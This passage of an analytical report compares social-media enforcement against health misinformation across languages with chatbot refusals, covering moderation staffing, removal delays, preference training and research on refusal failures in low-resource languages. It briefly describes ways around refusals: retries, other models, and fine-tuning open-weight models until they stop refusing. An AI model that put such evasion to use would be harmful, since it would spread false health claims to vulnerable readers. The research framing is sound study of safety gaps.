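These figures measure what people were likely to see, not how well a platform enforces its rules. A country can have high prevalence because its users post more falsehoods, because the recommendation software favours them, or because the platform removes too few. LinkedIn had the lowest prevalence in both rounds, at 1–2%, yet in the 2022 pilot it had left up most of the false vaccine posts that Science Feedback reported. Its users may post fewer false claims because their posts appear next to their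 job histories.

Comparisons between countries also need some caution, because a different team of fact-checkers rated the posts in each one. X offers no search filter for Slovak, so the researchers used the Czech one and discarded posts irrelevant to Slovakia. Even so, smaller languages did not always fare worse in the results. French has far more speakers and digital text than Slovak, yet French TikTok had the highest prevalence of all.

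### Moderators who read the language

The shortage of moderators is the easiest cause to document, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many they have for each official EU language. In X's first report, all 2,294 moderators worked in English, while 81 knew German, 52 French, 41 Portuguese and one Dutch, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). The Daily Dot adds that 12 spoke Arabic and two Hebrew.

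Raw counts of moderators can mislead, since a language with fewer posts needs fewer moderators. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. They took staffing figures from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They estimated the volume of content from 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos, and identified the language of each with software they had calibrated against native speakers' judgements.

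On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had 7–9% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives X's English figure as 27 moderators per million daily posts, which would leave Spanish with about two. Italian had roughly the same number of moderators as Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts. About 16 million of X's users in the EU (14%) had no moderator for their national language.

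Tonneau and colleagues found that YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators relative to content for most EU languages than for English. The exceptions were Spanish and Portuguese, whose speakers are mostly in Latin America. Averaged over Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, YouTube's staffing was 55% of the English level, compared with 7.5% on X. YouTube, Meta and TikTok also had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat left out several. A shortage outside English is therefore a company's choice and not an unavoidable result of running a worldwide service. In *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez studied the EU disclosures and also found large differences in moderators per language.

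These counts don't measure how many false health posts stay up because of staffing levels. Moderators deal with every kind of violation, and nobody knows whether 27 moderators per million English posts is enough. The closest estimate is for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models how much hateful content X's reported staff could review if they spent 31% of their effort on it, and puts the share at about 1% in Spanish and 25% in German.

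Staffing alone does not easily explain the results for Spanish. It was among the worst-staffed languages on both X and YouTube in 2023–24, but one of the best-protected in Avaaz's later rounds. Both findings can be right, because they cover different platforms and years. Platforms also use fact-checkers and matching software against false health claims, and these can partly make up for a lack of moderators.

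### Detection software

Platforms rely on software to find most violations, so a flaw in how it handles one language affects far more posts than a moderator's mistake. Most languages have few labelled examples for training the software. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reports that Facebook's hate-speech detection worked in only 40 languages around the time the pandemic began.

Later research suggests the problem has persisted. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 review which found that the multilingual models used for moderation were trained on far more English than any other language and worked substantially better in English. It also cites AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages labelled by native speakers. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. Posts that mix two languages in a sentence, or use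 the script of one language to write another, are also harder to moderate because they resemble the training examples for neither.

A language with millions of speakers can still lack examples for training moderation systems. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI specialists who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, four languages in which moderation error rates are typically high. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, studied the same four languages, and its account for the Social Science Research Council also points to scarce training data. Both projects relied heavily on interviews, which are good for identifying a likely cause but can't measure how large its effect is.

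The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their moderation software in each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports for the second half of 2025 and found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country.

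The most useful of these figures is recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Facebook reported a recall of 52% across all its rules and languages, alongside an accuracy of 100%. Both figures can be true because most posts break no rule. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are violations. Software that catches 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly flags 22 other posts makes 502 mistakes in a million decisions. Its accuracy rounds to 100%, even though it missed almost half of the violations.

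Comparing platforms on these numbers is risky. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and nearly 100% for advertisements. X reported almost 99%, but it also reported to the EU database that practically none of its decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues found many such inconsistencies, and the companies probably calculate the figures differently. None of these figures is specific to health.

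### Debunked claims that come back in another form

Once a fact-checker has rated a post, the platform should be able to find copies of it without judging the claim again. Avaaz's figures suggest that this often failed on Facebook. The company's fact-checking partners had already checked 66% of the posts it took no action on in 2021, and 65% of the posts it left unlabelled in 2020.

Translation makes false posts harder to recognise. In 2020 Avaaz traced 28 versions of a post with bad medical advice, including the claim that holding your breath for ten seconds tests for COVID-19. The versions were in eight languages, including Portuguese, Burmese and Punjabi, and credited the advice to different hospitals and health authorities. The Associated Press, a Facebook partner, debunked the claim on 12 March 2020, but unlabelled versions were still spreading in April.

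Translation can't fully explain why the German post with the Harris claim went unlabelled, because the claim had been fact-checked in German. Avaaz notes that both Reuters and the German organisation Correctiv had fact-checked it for Facebook.

Facebook also missed copies written in the same language as posts it had labelled. Avaaz found 12 versions of a Spanish post claiming that masks cause cancer, and Facebook had labelled only one. The versions used the same picture of a masked zombie, which should have been easy to match. Across seven storylines, 63% of the 51 copies and variants had no label. That percentage overstates the failure, though, because Avaaz included a storyline only if it could find both labelled and unlabelled versions.

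A mistranslation can create a falsehood. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Are we vaccinated against disinformation* traces a rumour about children killed by a vaccine to a video in Wolof, a language of Senegal, which mentions no dead children. Few viewers elsewhere could check what the video said. Fact-checkers debunked the story within weeks and platforms flagged posts containing it, but people in Bulgaria kept citing it as proof that vaccines contain nanotechnology. Bontcheva argues that platforms lack the translation technology to deal with disinformation in smaller languages. For this kind of rumour, they would need to connect a Bulgarian post with a debunking of a Wolof video.

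### Fact-checkers in the country

Facebook's labels depended on outside fact-checkers, and the company had no partner in Bulgaria at first. The news agency AFP began fact-checking in Bulgarian in mid-March 2021, according to Medical Xpress (2021), and about half of its early articles were about the coronavirus. But Bontcheva dates Facebook's partnership with AFP's Bulgarian service to 2022, and says the service then had one full-time fact-checker for a country of several million people.

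A shortage of fact-checkers also makes its effects hard to see. If one person can check only a few claims a week, few posts will be rated, and Facebook can label nearly all of them while thousands of unrated posts circulate. Bontcheva warns that platforms may look more effective in small countries for this reason. Avaaz's method would have the same weakness in Bulgaria, because it starts with posts that somebody has checked.

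In the countries Avaaz did study, fact-checker coverage probably explains only part of the gap, because at most a third of the posts that received no action lacked a partner's fact-check. But Avaaz gave that share for all languages together. If most of the unchecked posts were Italian, coverage would matter more for Italian than the overall figure suggests.

Fact-checking coverage depends mainly on the country and only indirectly on the language. A fact-check from Madrid can serve readers in Bolivia if the same rumour has reached both places and the platform uses the rating in both. Readers in Bulgaria lack this option because Bulgarian is not the main language of any larger country.

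### Money and outside pressure

Most of the other causes depend on spending, because companies decide how many moderators to hire, how much software to build and which fact-checkers to pay. The best-known figure dates from 2021, when journalists were reporting on internal Facebook documents. *Think Outside the Data* cites a press report from that year that Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for fighting misinformation to the United States.

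A single percentage reported at second hand should be treated cautiously, and much depends on what Facebook counted. Money for outside fact-checkers might come from a separate budget, and software paid for in the United States can also work abroad. But most of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, so spending would look disproportionate unless the figure were badly wrong.

Bontcheva examined the monthly COVID-19 reports that Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter submitted in Europe and found that five countries received a balanced mix of measures, while the platforms largely ignored smaller and Eastern European countries. The favoured countries tended to have large populations, some English speakers or regulators with existing powers. In *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, Leung attributes the low investment in smaller languages to platforms putting profit first.

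Profit doesn't explain every case. According to The Media Leader, Tonneau and colleagues suggested that advertising revenue might encourage spending on wealthy markets but that high wages there could discourage it. They also mentioned uneven regulation. X had more moderators for German than for English, relative to the amount of content in each language. Germany is a rich advertising market and also regulates platforms strictly, so it's hard to tell which mattered.

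Spanish is the best example of outside pressure. The share of false Spanish posts without action fell from 70% (7 of 10) to 33% (5 of 15) between Avaaz's first two rounds. Avaaz suggests this may be due to press attention to Spanish misinformation during the 2020 US election, together with lobbying by civil society groups, including Avaaz itself. But Avaaz has an interest in believing that its campaigns work, and with so few posts the fall could easily be chance. The June figure of 20% fits the trend but also covers other platforms.

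The evidence that pressure works is firmer for individual posts. On 8 April 2020 Avaaz sent Facebook a list of posts it thought broke the company's rules, and by 14 April Facebook had removed 17 of them. Those removals helped only where somebody had compiled a list. Facebook deleted a Spanish post that recommended gargling with salt or vinegar, after people had shared it 31,000 times, but left 2,611 copies up.

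The company may also have treated Spanish better because it focused on its home market, the United States, where tens of millions of people speak the language. Italian had no comparable audience there, and Avaaz found no improvement for Italian.

### Raters for crowd notes

The newest cause is the shortage of Community Notes raters that the Oversight Board warned about. It did not contribute to the gaps of 2020 and 2021. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines this shortage in Greek posts on X. A small language may have too few raters even if their political views are fairly balanced. The paper also cites a 2025 study that found that participation in Community Notes varied widely across languages.

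When the pool of volunteers is small, fewer people write notes, and each note takes longer to collect ratings from both sides of a disagreement. A company can fix a shortage of moderators by hiring, but it can't fix this one that way because the system depends on volunteers. These causes can accumulate in a single language. In Greek, for example, Tonneau and colleagues found that X offered its interface but had no moderators.

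### Six causes of uneven enforcement

1. **Moderators:** the platform has too few people who can read the language. This produces a language gap.
2. **Detection software:** the software has learned from too few labelled examples in the language and misses more violations. This also produces a language gap.
3. **Matching:** the platform fails to recognise a debunked claim after someone has translated or altered it. Translation produces a language gap, but the failure also occurs within a single language.
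4. **Fact-checkers:** too few organisations check claims in the country, or the platform has no partner there. This is mainly a jurisdiction gap, and it becomes a language gap where one country has most of the speakers.
5. **Spending and pressure:** the company puts its money where revenue, regulators or the press demand it. This begins as a difference between markets and makes the first four causes better or worse.
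6. **Raters:** too few volunteers rate crowd notes in the language. This produces a language gap on platforms that rely on such notes.

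## How refusing differs from removing after publication

A platform usually removes a false vaccine post after people have read it, whereas a chatbot that refuses to write one acts before the post exists. Removal and refusal also differ in who learns of the decision and what anyone can do about a mistake.

| | Acting on a post | Refusing a request |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Usually hours to months after publication | Before the text exists |
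| **What the company judges** | A finished post with an author and an audience | A request, before anyone knows where the text will go |
| **Who sees the decision** | The author, plus other users if there is a label | The person who asked |
| **Appeal** | Available for many decisions | Usually none |
| **Correcting an error** | The platform restores the post, or removes it late | The developer changes the model, which affects only later requests |
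| **Testing every language beforehand** | Possible for software, harder for reviewers and fact-checkers | Possible with translated requests |

Timing matters most here, because it determines how many people a language gap affects.

### How much a late removal prevents

Avaaz's early 2021 figures imply action rates of 74% for English posts fact-checked in the United States and 44% for non-English posts, with average delays of 24 and 30 days. Suppose that a post's daily views halve every 7 days. The share of views still ahead after *t* days is then 2^(−t/7), and the share that removal prevents is:

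- English: 74% × 9.3% still ahead on day 24 = 6.9% of views
- Other languages: 44% × 5.1% still ahead on day 30 = 2.3% of views

Every refusal stops a request, so if a chatbot refused 74% of requests in one language and 44% in the other, the shares it stopped would differ by the full 30 points. On the platform, the same gap in action rates changes exposure by less than 5 points, because late removal prevents little of it in either language.

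Even 6.9% is probably too high. The calculation counts every action as a removal, but Facebook often only labeled posts, which left them visible. Real posts also fade much faster than the assumed 7-day half-life implies.

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) followed public Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Half of a post's engagement (likes, comments and shares) arrived within a median of three hours, and 83.5% within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) measured views rather than engagement and found that items reached 95% of their total views in a median of about three days.

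No single half-life fits these figures, because posts draw attention quickly at first and then slowly for a long time. *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* (2019) reports that a typical post on a Facebook page gets 97% of its reactions in the first week. If views follow the same pattern, at most 3% are still to come on day 24 or day 30. Removal would therefore prevent at most 2.2% of views in English and 1.3% in other languages.

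The next table applies the two action rates at different times.

| When the platform acts | Views still ahead | Prevented at 74% | Prevented at 44% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 24 or 30 (assumed 7-day half-life) | 9.3% or 5.1% | 6.9% | 2.3% | 5 points |
| 48 hours (measured engagement) | 16.5% | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| 3 hours (measured engagement) | 50% | 37% | 22% | 15 points |
| Before publication | 100% | 74% | 44% | 30 points |

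An average delay can also understate how many views removal prevents. If a platform removes half of its posts on day 2 and half on day 46, the average delay is 24 days. With a 7-day half-life, removing every post on day 24 would prevent 9.3% of views, but this split prevents an average of 42% because the early removals prevent so much. Using the measured engagement figures, the 42% falls to between 8% and 10%.

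These calculations cover a single post, but a false claim reaches a new audience each time someone copies it. A late decision can therefore still be useful if the platform applies it to new copies, which Facebook often failed to do.

### How fast platforms have been

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news sources around the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. They used the record of other posts on the same page to estimate how much engagement each removed post would have received. In the weeks before the riot, the median removed post had been up for about 21 hours, and removal prevented 21% of its expected engagement.

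On 12 January, Facebook began removing older posts, apparently applying a new policy retroactively. For posts that had been up for more than 30 hours, these removals prevented only 0.6% of expected engagement. Edelson and colleagues later estimated that removals overall prevented 24–30%.

Facebook acted much faster in these two studies than in Avaaz's sample, perhaps because the posts were of a different type. Edelson told Northeastern University that most of the removed posts in the later study were spam, which Facebook can remove without waiting for a fact-checker. The earlier study could not establish why any particular post had disappeared.

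Illegal content often stayed up much longer. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used platforms' own reports to the European Union for 2024 to estimate average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. Most of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, so the 286-day average is a poor guide to how quickly YouTube handles videos promoting false cures. Using the same source, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, found a consistent one-month lag in some of Facebook's actions, possibly because of scheduled batch reviews.

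Truong and colleagues then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal cut exposure by roughly 95% or more when the average delay was less than nine hours, and by about 60% when it was one day. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* models viral falsehoods, and in that model removal loses its effect faster. Complete removal after 30 minutes cuts total posts on a topic by 94%, but after four hours it cuts them by only 56%.

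Most platforms act quickly once someone notifies them. Truong and colleagues cite median response times of under 24 hours, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone reports or detects the post. Platforms could therefore act on a smaller share of posts, and act later, in languages with weak detection software and few people reporting posts.

The same delay can also let a video reach more of its audience in one country than in another. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) measured how long videos took to reach half of their first-day views and found national averages from 4 to 15 hours. If a platform removes a video after 8 hours everywhere, it acts before the halfway point in some countries and well after it in others.

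### When a false text has to get past both

Someone who wants a chatbot to write a false health post has to get past the model first and the platform second. Let *r* be the refusal rate, *a* the platform's action rate and *w* the share of views still ahead when the platform acts. The share of potential exposure that gets through is:

(1 − r)(1 − a·w)

Take the invented refusal rates from the earlier example, 95% in English and 90% in another language, and combine them with the action rates and 7-day half-life used above:

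- English: 0.05 × (1 − 0.74 × 0.093) = 4.7%
- Other language: 0.10 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.051) = 9.8%

Readers of the other language see 2.1 times as much of the false material. The chatbot's refusal gap alone doubles their exposure, and the platform's much larger gap raises it by only about a further 5%.

If the platform acted within three hours in both languages, when half of the views were still to come, the figures would fall to 3.2% and 7.8%. Everyone would be better protected, but readers of the other language would now see 2.5 times as much misinformation as English readers. When the same language has several gaps, they compound, and the platform accounts for more of the problem as its removals get faster.

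The formula assumes that the two stages fail independently, but they may not. A calm paragraph of invented statistics might get past the model because it doesn't sound harmful, then get past the platform's software for the same reason. More misinformation would then get through than the formula predicts.

It also counts every text as having the same potential audience. Northeastern University reports that the top 1% of posts drew 58% of engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian. A platform can see which posts are spreading and review those first, so the action rate in the formula should be weighted by views. Facebook didn't seem to gain much from this advantage in late 2020. Goldstein and colleagues found that the viral posts it removed had stayed up for a median of 24 hours, slightly longer than other removed posts. A chatbot can't see how far a text is spreading, because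 the text has no audience when the request arrives.

Some users read the answer without posting it. No platform reviews that text, so the second part of the formula does not apply, and exposure depends only on what the model writes.

### Ways around a refusal

A refused user can ask another model, so a gap between languages in one chatbot's refusals may overstate the difference in what users end up with. If a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for a false text in English and 90% in another language, and half of the refused users get the text elsewhere, the text still gets written 52.5% of the time in English and 55% in the other language. The first chatbot's gap then hardly matters. It matters most where people have only one usable model, or where all the available models have the same weakness. Speakers of a low-resource language, which has little digital text to train on, may have only one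 usable model because fewer models write the language well.

Refusal is more limited in open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Developers can't recall downloaded copies. If testers later find that the model writes vaccine falsehoods in Tagalog, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also run the model without the developer's filters, or train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

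A single altered model that writes good Tagalog therefore limits how much all other models' refusals can achieve in that language. Refusals can still achieve more with ordinary users, who may not know how to find or run such a model, than with an organised disinformation campaign.

Chatbots can also give different answers to the same request. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being refused every time. At a refusal rate of 90%, that chance is 59%. A 5-point gap on the first attempt becomes an 18-point gap after five. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time and others almost never, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, a test with one attempt per request can understate the difference between languages for a persistent user.

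Researchers could find the unlabelled posts in Avaaz's study because the posts were public. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers can't search them for false answers given to other people. If one of those answers later appears on Facebook, there may be no sign of which model wrote it. Outsiders can measure how a model responds to test requests, but only the developer can see how often real users make similar ones.

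### One update for every market

Refusal also has practical advantages over removal. A chatbot doesn't need a Bulgarian-speaking reviewer on duty to decline a request in Bulgarian. Requests don't queue for local review, so a sudden rumour can't overwhelm the staff. People are still needed, but earlier, to write the training examples and check the results.

When a developer fixes a weakness in a model it runs on its own servers, one update can reach users in every country. To fix the same weakness, a platform may have to hire moderators in one market and find a fact-checking partner in another. But an update can spread errors just as widely. One that made a model refuse ordinary questions about insulin in Hindi would affect Hindi speakers everywhere until the developer noticed.

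Developers can look for such problems before release with translated requests, and they can use as many as they like. Size matters for small gaps. With refusal rates of 95% and 90% and 100 requests in each language, the margin of error on the 5-point gap is about 7 points. With 1,000 requests in each language, it falls to about 2 points:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.023

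A platform can similarly test its detection software on labelled posts, but it can't test in advance whether a fact-checker in Sofia will get to next month's rumour in time. A chatbot test is also limited, because the translated requests can only cover claims that somebody has already thought of.

### Appeals and corrections

According to the Oversight Board, Meta took down 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation from March 2020 to July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them (4.8%) through appeal. That percentage isn't Meta's error rate, because some people with a good case never appealed, and appeals against removal don't cover false posts that stayed up. The totals also combine all languages, so we can't tell from them whether Meta made more mistakes in some languages than in others.

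Appeals against labels were weaker. The Board recommended giving users greater ability to contest a fact-checker's label and ensuring that the fact-checker who applied it did not also decide the appeal.

A chatbot user whose request is refused usually can't appeal. The user can rephrase the question or try again, which may be faster than an appeal for someone with a harmless question about medicine. But a successful second attempt helps only that person, because no reviewer examines the first refusal and the next user may get the same one. Someone who speaks only Hindi also can't retry in English, as a bilingual user could.

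A wrong refusal affects the person looking for information, whereas a wrong removal also affects the author and the post's readers. The platform can at least restore the post if the evidence changes. If it lets a falsehood through, it can still remove or label the post later, which does little about past exposure but gives future readers some protection. A chatbot developer can correct the model but can't withdraw text that users have already copied.

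Truong and colleagues discuss a trade-off between speed and accuracy that applies even more strongly to refusal. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with strict removal deadlines partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's decision. Truong and colleagues suggest removing only obvious cases at once and reducing the visibility of uncertain ones during a review. A chatbot has to respond within seconds, so it can't wait for a reviewer to distinguish a false claim about heart attacks from a true one about myocarditis. But it can give an accurate answer instead of the requested falsehood, which a platform can't do when it judges someone else's post.

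### The EU's public record of decisions

The European Commission runs the public database where platforms report their moderation decisions. Each entry is a "statement of reasons", which the platform must also send to the affected user. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, point out that the law requires each statement to include information on how to contest the decision, but the database has no field for this information.

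The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out the database's fields, requires platforms to name the countries where a restriction applies but lets them omit the language of the content. An update in July 2025 left the language field optional. The database is therefore better suited to finding enforcement gaps between countries than between languages.

The social media platforms that AlgoSoc studied left the language field blank, but some other services fill it in. Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and found that about half specified a language, all of them from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When transparency falls short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found little improvement among social media platforms. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never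 filled in any optional field.

That also makes health misinformation hard to find. The current schema has one keyword for misinformation and disinformation and another for risks to public health, but both are optional. The free-text explanations are often no more helpful. In the 2023 sample, Facebook explained every violation of its terms as a breach of "sections 3.2".

Some of the records are also unreliable. Tessa and colleagues found 12,010 TikTok statements in which the moderation date came before the publication date. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only about 170,000.

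The database cannot currently record chatbot refusals, because each statement must include the date when someone uploaded or posted the content, and a refused text has no such date. This does not settle whether EU law covers chatbots in other ways. A similar register for refusals would need to record the model version, the language of the request and the rule behind the decision, without exposing private conversations.

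## How a refusal learned in one language carries over to others

Chatbots often learn to refuse harmful requests from training that is mostly in English, so whether they refuse in Bulgarian depends on whether that training carries over. In small models, it tends to carry over well to languages with plenty of digital text and badly to those with little, though researchers disagree about why.

### Training a model to refuse

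A language model's initial training on text teaches it to continue a passage but not to decline requests. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, including refusals. Next, they train it on pairs of answers to the same request, where people or another model have marked one answer as better.

In the older version of this second step, developers train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate model and train directly on the pairs. Their method makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

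L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- **x** is the request, **y_w** the better answer and **y_l** the worse one (for "win" and "lose").
- **π_θ(y | x)** is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x. θ stands for the model's parameters, which training changes.
- **π_ref(y | x)** is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.
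- **β** is a positive number. The larger it is, the less the model has to move away from the frozen copy to reduce the loss.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **E** is the average over all pairs in the training set.

Each fraction compares an answer's probability now with its probability before preference training. The loss falls when the better answer's fraction rises relative to the worse answer's.

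Suppose a user asks for a Facebook post saying that the measles vaccine causes infertility. The better answer declines and explains that there is no evidence for the claim, and the worse answer is the post. With β = 0.1 and invented probabilities, the loss for this pair changes as follows:

| Stage | Probability of the refusal | Probability of the post | Number inside σ | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
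| Start | unchanged | unchanged | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Later | 10 times higher | 10 times lower | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Later still | 1,000 times higher | 1,000 times lower | 1.38 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A thousandfold change in an answer's probability can come from small changes in the probabilities of its words, because these multiply. In a 100-word answer, each word only has to become about 7% more likely.

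Pairs the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on training. This pair's weight is 1 − σ, so it drops from 0.50 to 0.20 as the model learns to rank the refusal higher.

### Where English comes in

The formula doesn't refer to language, but if the training set has no Italian pairs, Italian answers don't affect the loss. The loss could fall almost to zero while the model remained as likely as before to write the Italian version of the vaccine post, and a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't notice.

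A refusal can still carry over because the model uses the same parameters for every language. Changing them so that the model declines a request in English also affects its answer to the same request in Italian. The effect should be larger if the model processes the two requests in similar ways, which is more likely for languages that appear often in its training data.

English tends to dominate both the text a model is first trained on and the examples used to teach it to refuse. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a review that found 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Those datasets are published, and the largest developers may use more languages in their private ones. Still, this closely parallels the situation of the platforms, whose detection software also had too few labelled examples outside English.

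The languages with the worst enforcement on Facebook aren't necessarily those in which AI models most often fail to refuse, though. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. In Italian, which had the worst record in Avaaz's Facebook samples, the models failed to refuse 1.0% to 9.6% of the requests, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. The range was 57% to 83% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but few digital resources.

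### A score and a threshold

With an open-weight model, researchers can examine what happens between the request and the refusal. As the model reads, it computes long lists of numbers. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) average these numbers separately for many harmful and many harmless requests. They draw a line from the harmless average to the harmful one, and a request's position along that line is its harmfulness score.

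Saying that a model "recognises" harm means only that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, not that the model understands why a false vaccine claim is dangerous.

In a simplified account, the model refuses when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the threshold is 1.5. If the mean score in English is 3.0, the model refuses 93% of harmful requests. If the mean in another language is 1.2, it refuses only 38%.

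The 38% alone doesn't show whether the model still recognises the harm, because that also depends on how harmless requests score. Suppose harmless requests average 0 in English. In the other language, they might have dropped to −1.8, by the same amount as the harmful ones, or stayed at 0.

| | English | Other language, all scores lower | Other language, only harmful scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
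| Mean score of harmful requests | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean score of harmless requests | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Harmful requests refused, threshold 1.5 | 93% | 38% | 38% |
| Harmless requests refused, threshold 1.5 | 7% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| Harmful requests refused, threshold −0.3 | – | 93% | 93% |
| Harmless requests refused, threshold −0.3 | – | 7% | 62% |

If all the scores are lower, the model still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it does in English, but it doesn't refuse the harmful ones. This is an action failure, and lowering the threshold fixes it completely.

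If scores are lower only for harmful requests, they overlap with the scores for ordinary ones, which is a recognition failure. Lowering the threshold would restore the refusals of harmful requests, but the model would also turn away 62% of people with ordinary questions.

### Recognition failure or action failure?

Aziz and colleagues argue in a June 2026 paper that the main problem is action failure. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the pages, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in languages with less than 0.1%, such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer.

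Yet the harmfulness score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. Aziz and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and most languages had one above 0.85. The harmfulness scores were lower overall, as one would expect from an action failure.

The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set a new threshold, and strengthened the refusal signal for requests above it. In the six languages with the least text, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while false refusals rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the new threshold had correctly flagged most of the requests it still failed to refuse.

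Wang and colleagues had put more weight on recognition. They measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate into clusters inside a model, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba. They concluded that weak separation was a key reason models answer harmful requests outside English.

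But their silhouette scores predict refusals poorly. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba than in German, even though the model failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Silhouette scores also reflect differences that have nothing to do with harm, such as the subject of a request. Two groups can therefore look mixed even when a single line separates them well, so the two papers' measurements don't contradict each other.

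#### Harmless requests that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, raise a more serious objection to the action-failure account. Aziz and colleagues used harmless requests that looked nothing like the harmful ones. A request for a cake recipe differs from a request for vaccine falsehoods in subject and vocabulary, so a score could separate the two without measuring harm.

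Balani and Panda compared tests that used unrelated harmless requests with tests that used harmless requests worded like harmful ones. They trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal numbers for English requests, then applied it to nine other languages. Some of the resulting AUCs were:

| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similarly worded harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
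| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing once the wording was similar. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about the same on an automatic quality measure, but the drop in Telugu was at least five times as large as in the other two, so poor translation can't be the whole explanation.

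The harder test is more relevant to health misinformation, where ordinary questions about vaccines and autism often resemble requests for false claims.

However, Balani and Panda trained their classifier only on English. It may have failed because the model represents harm differently in Amharic, not because the model doesn't represent harm in that language.

#### The July and August studies

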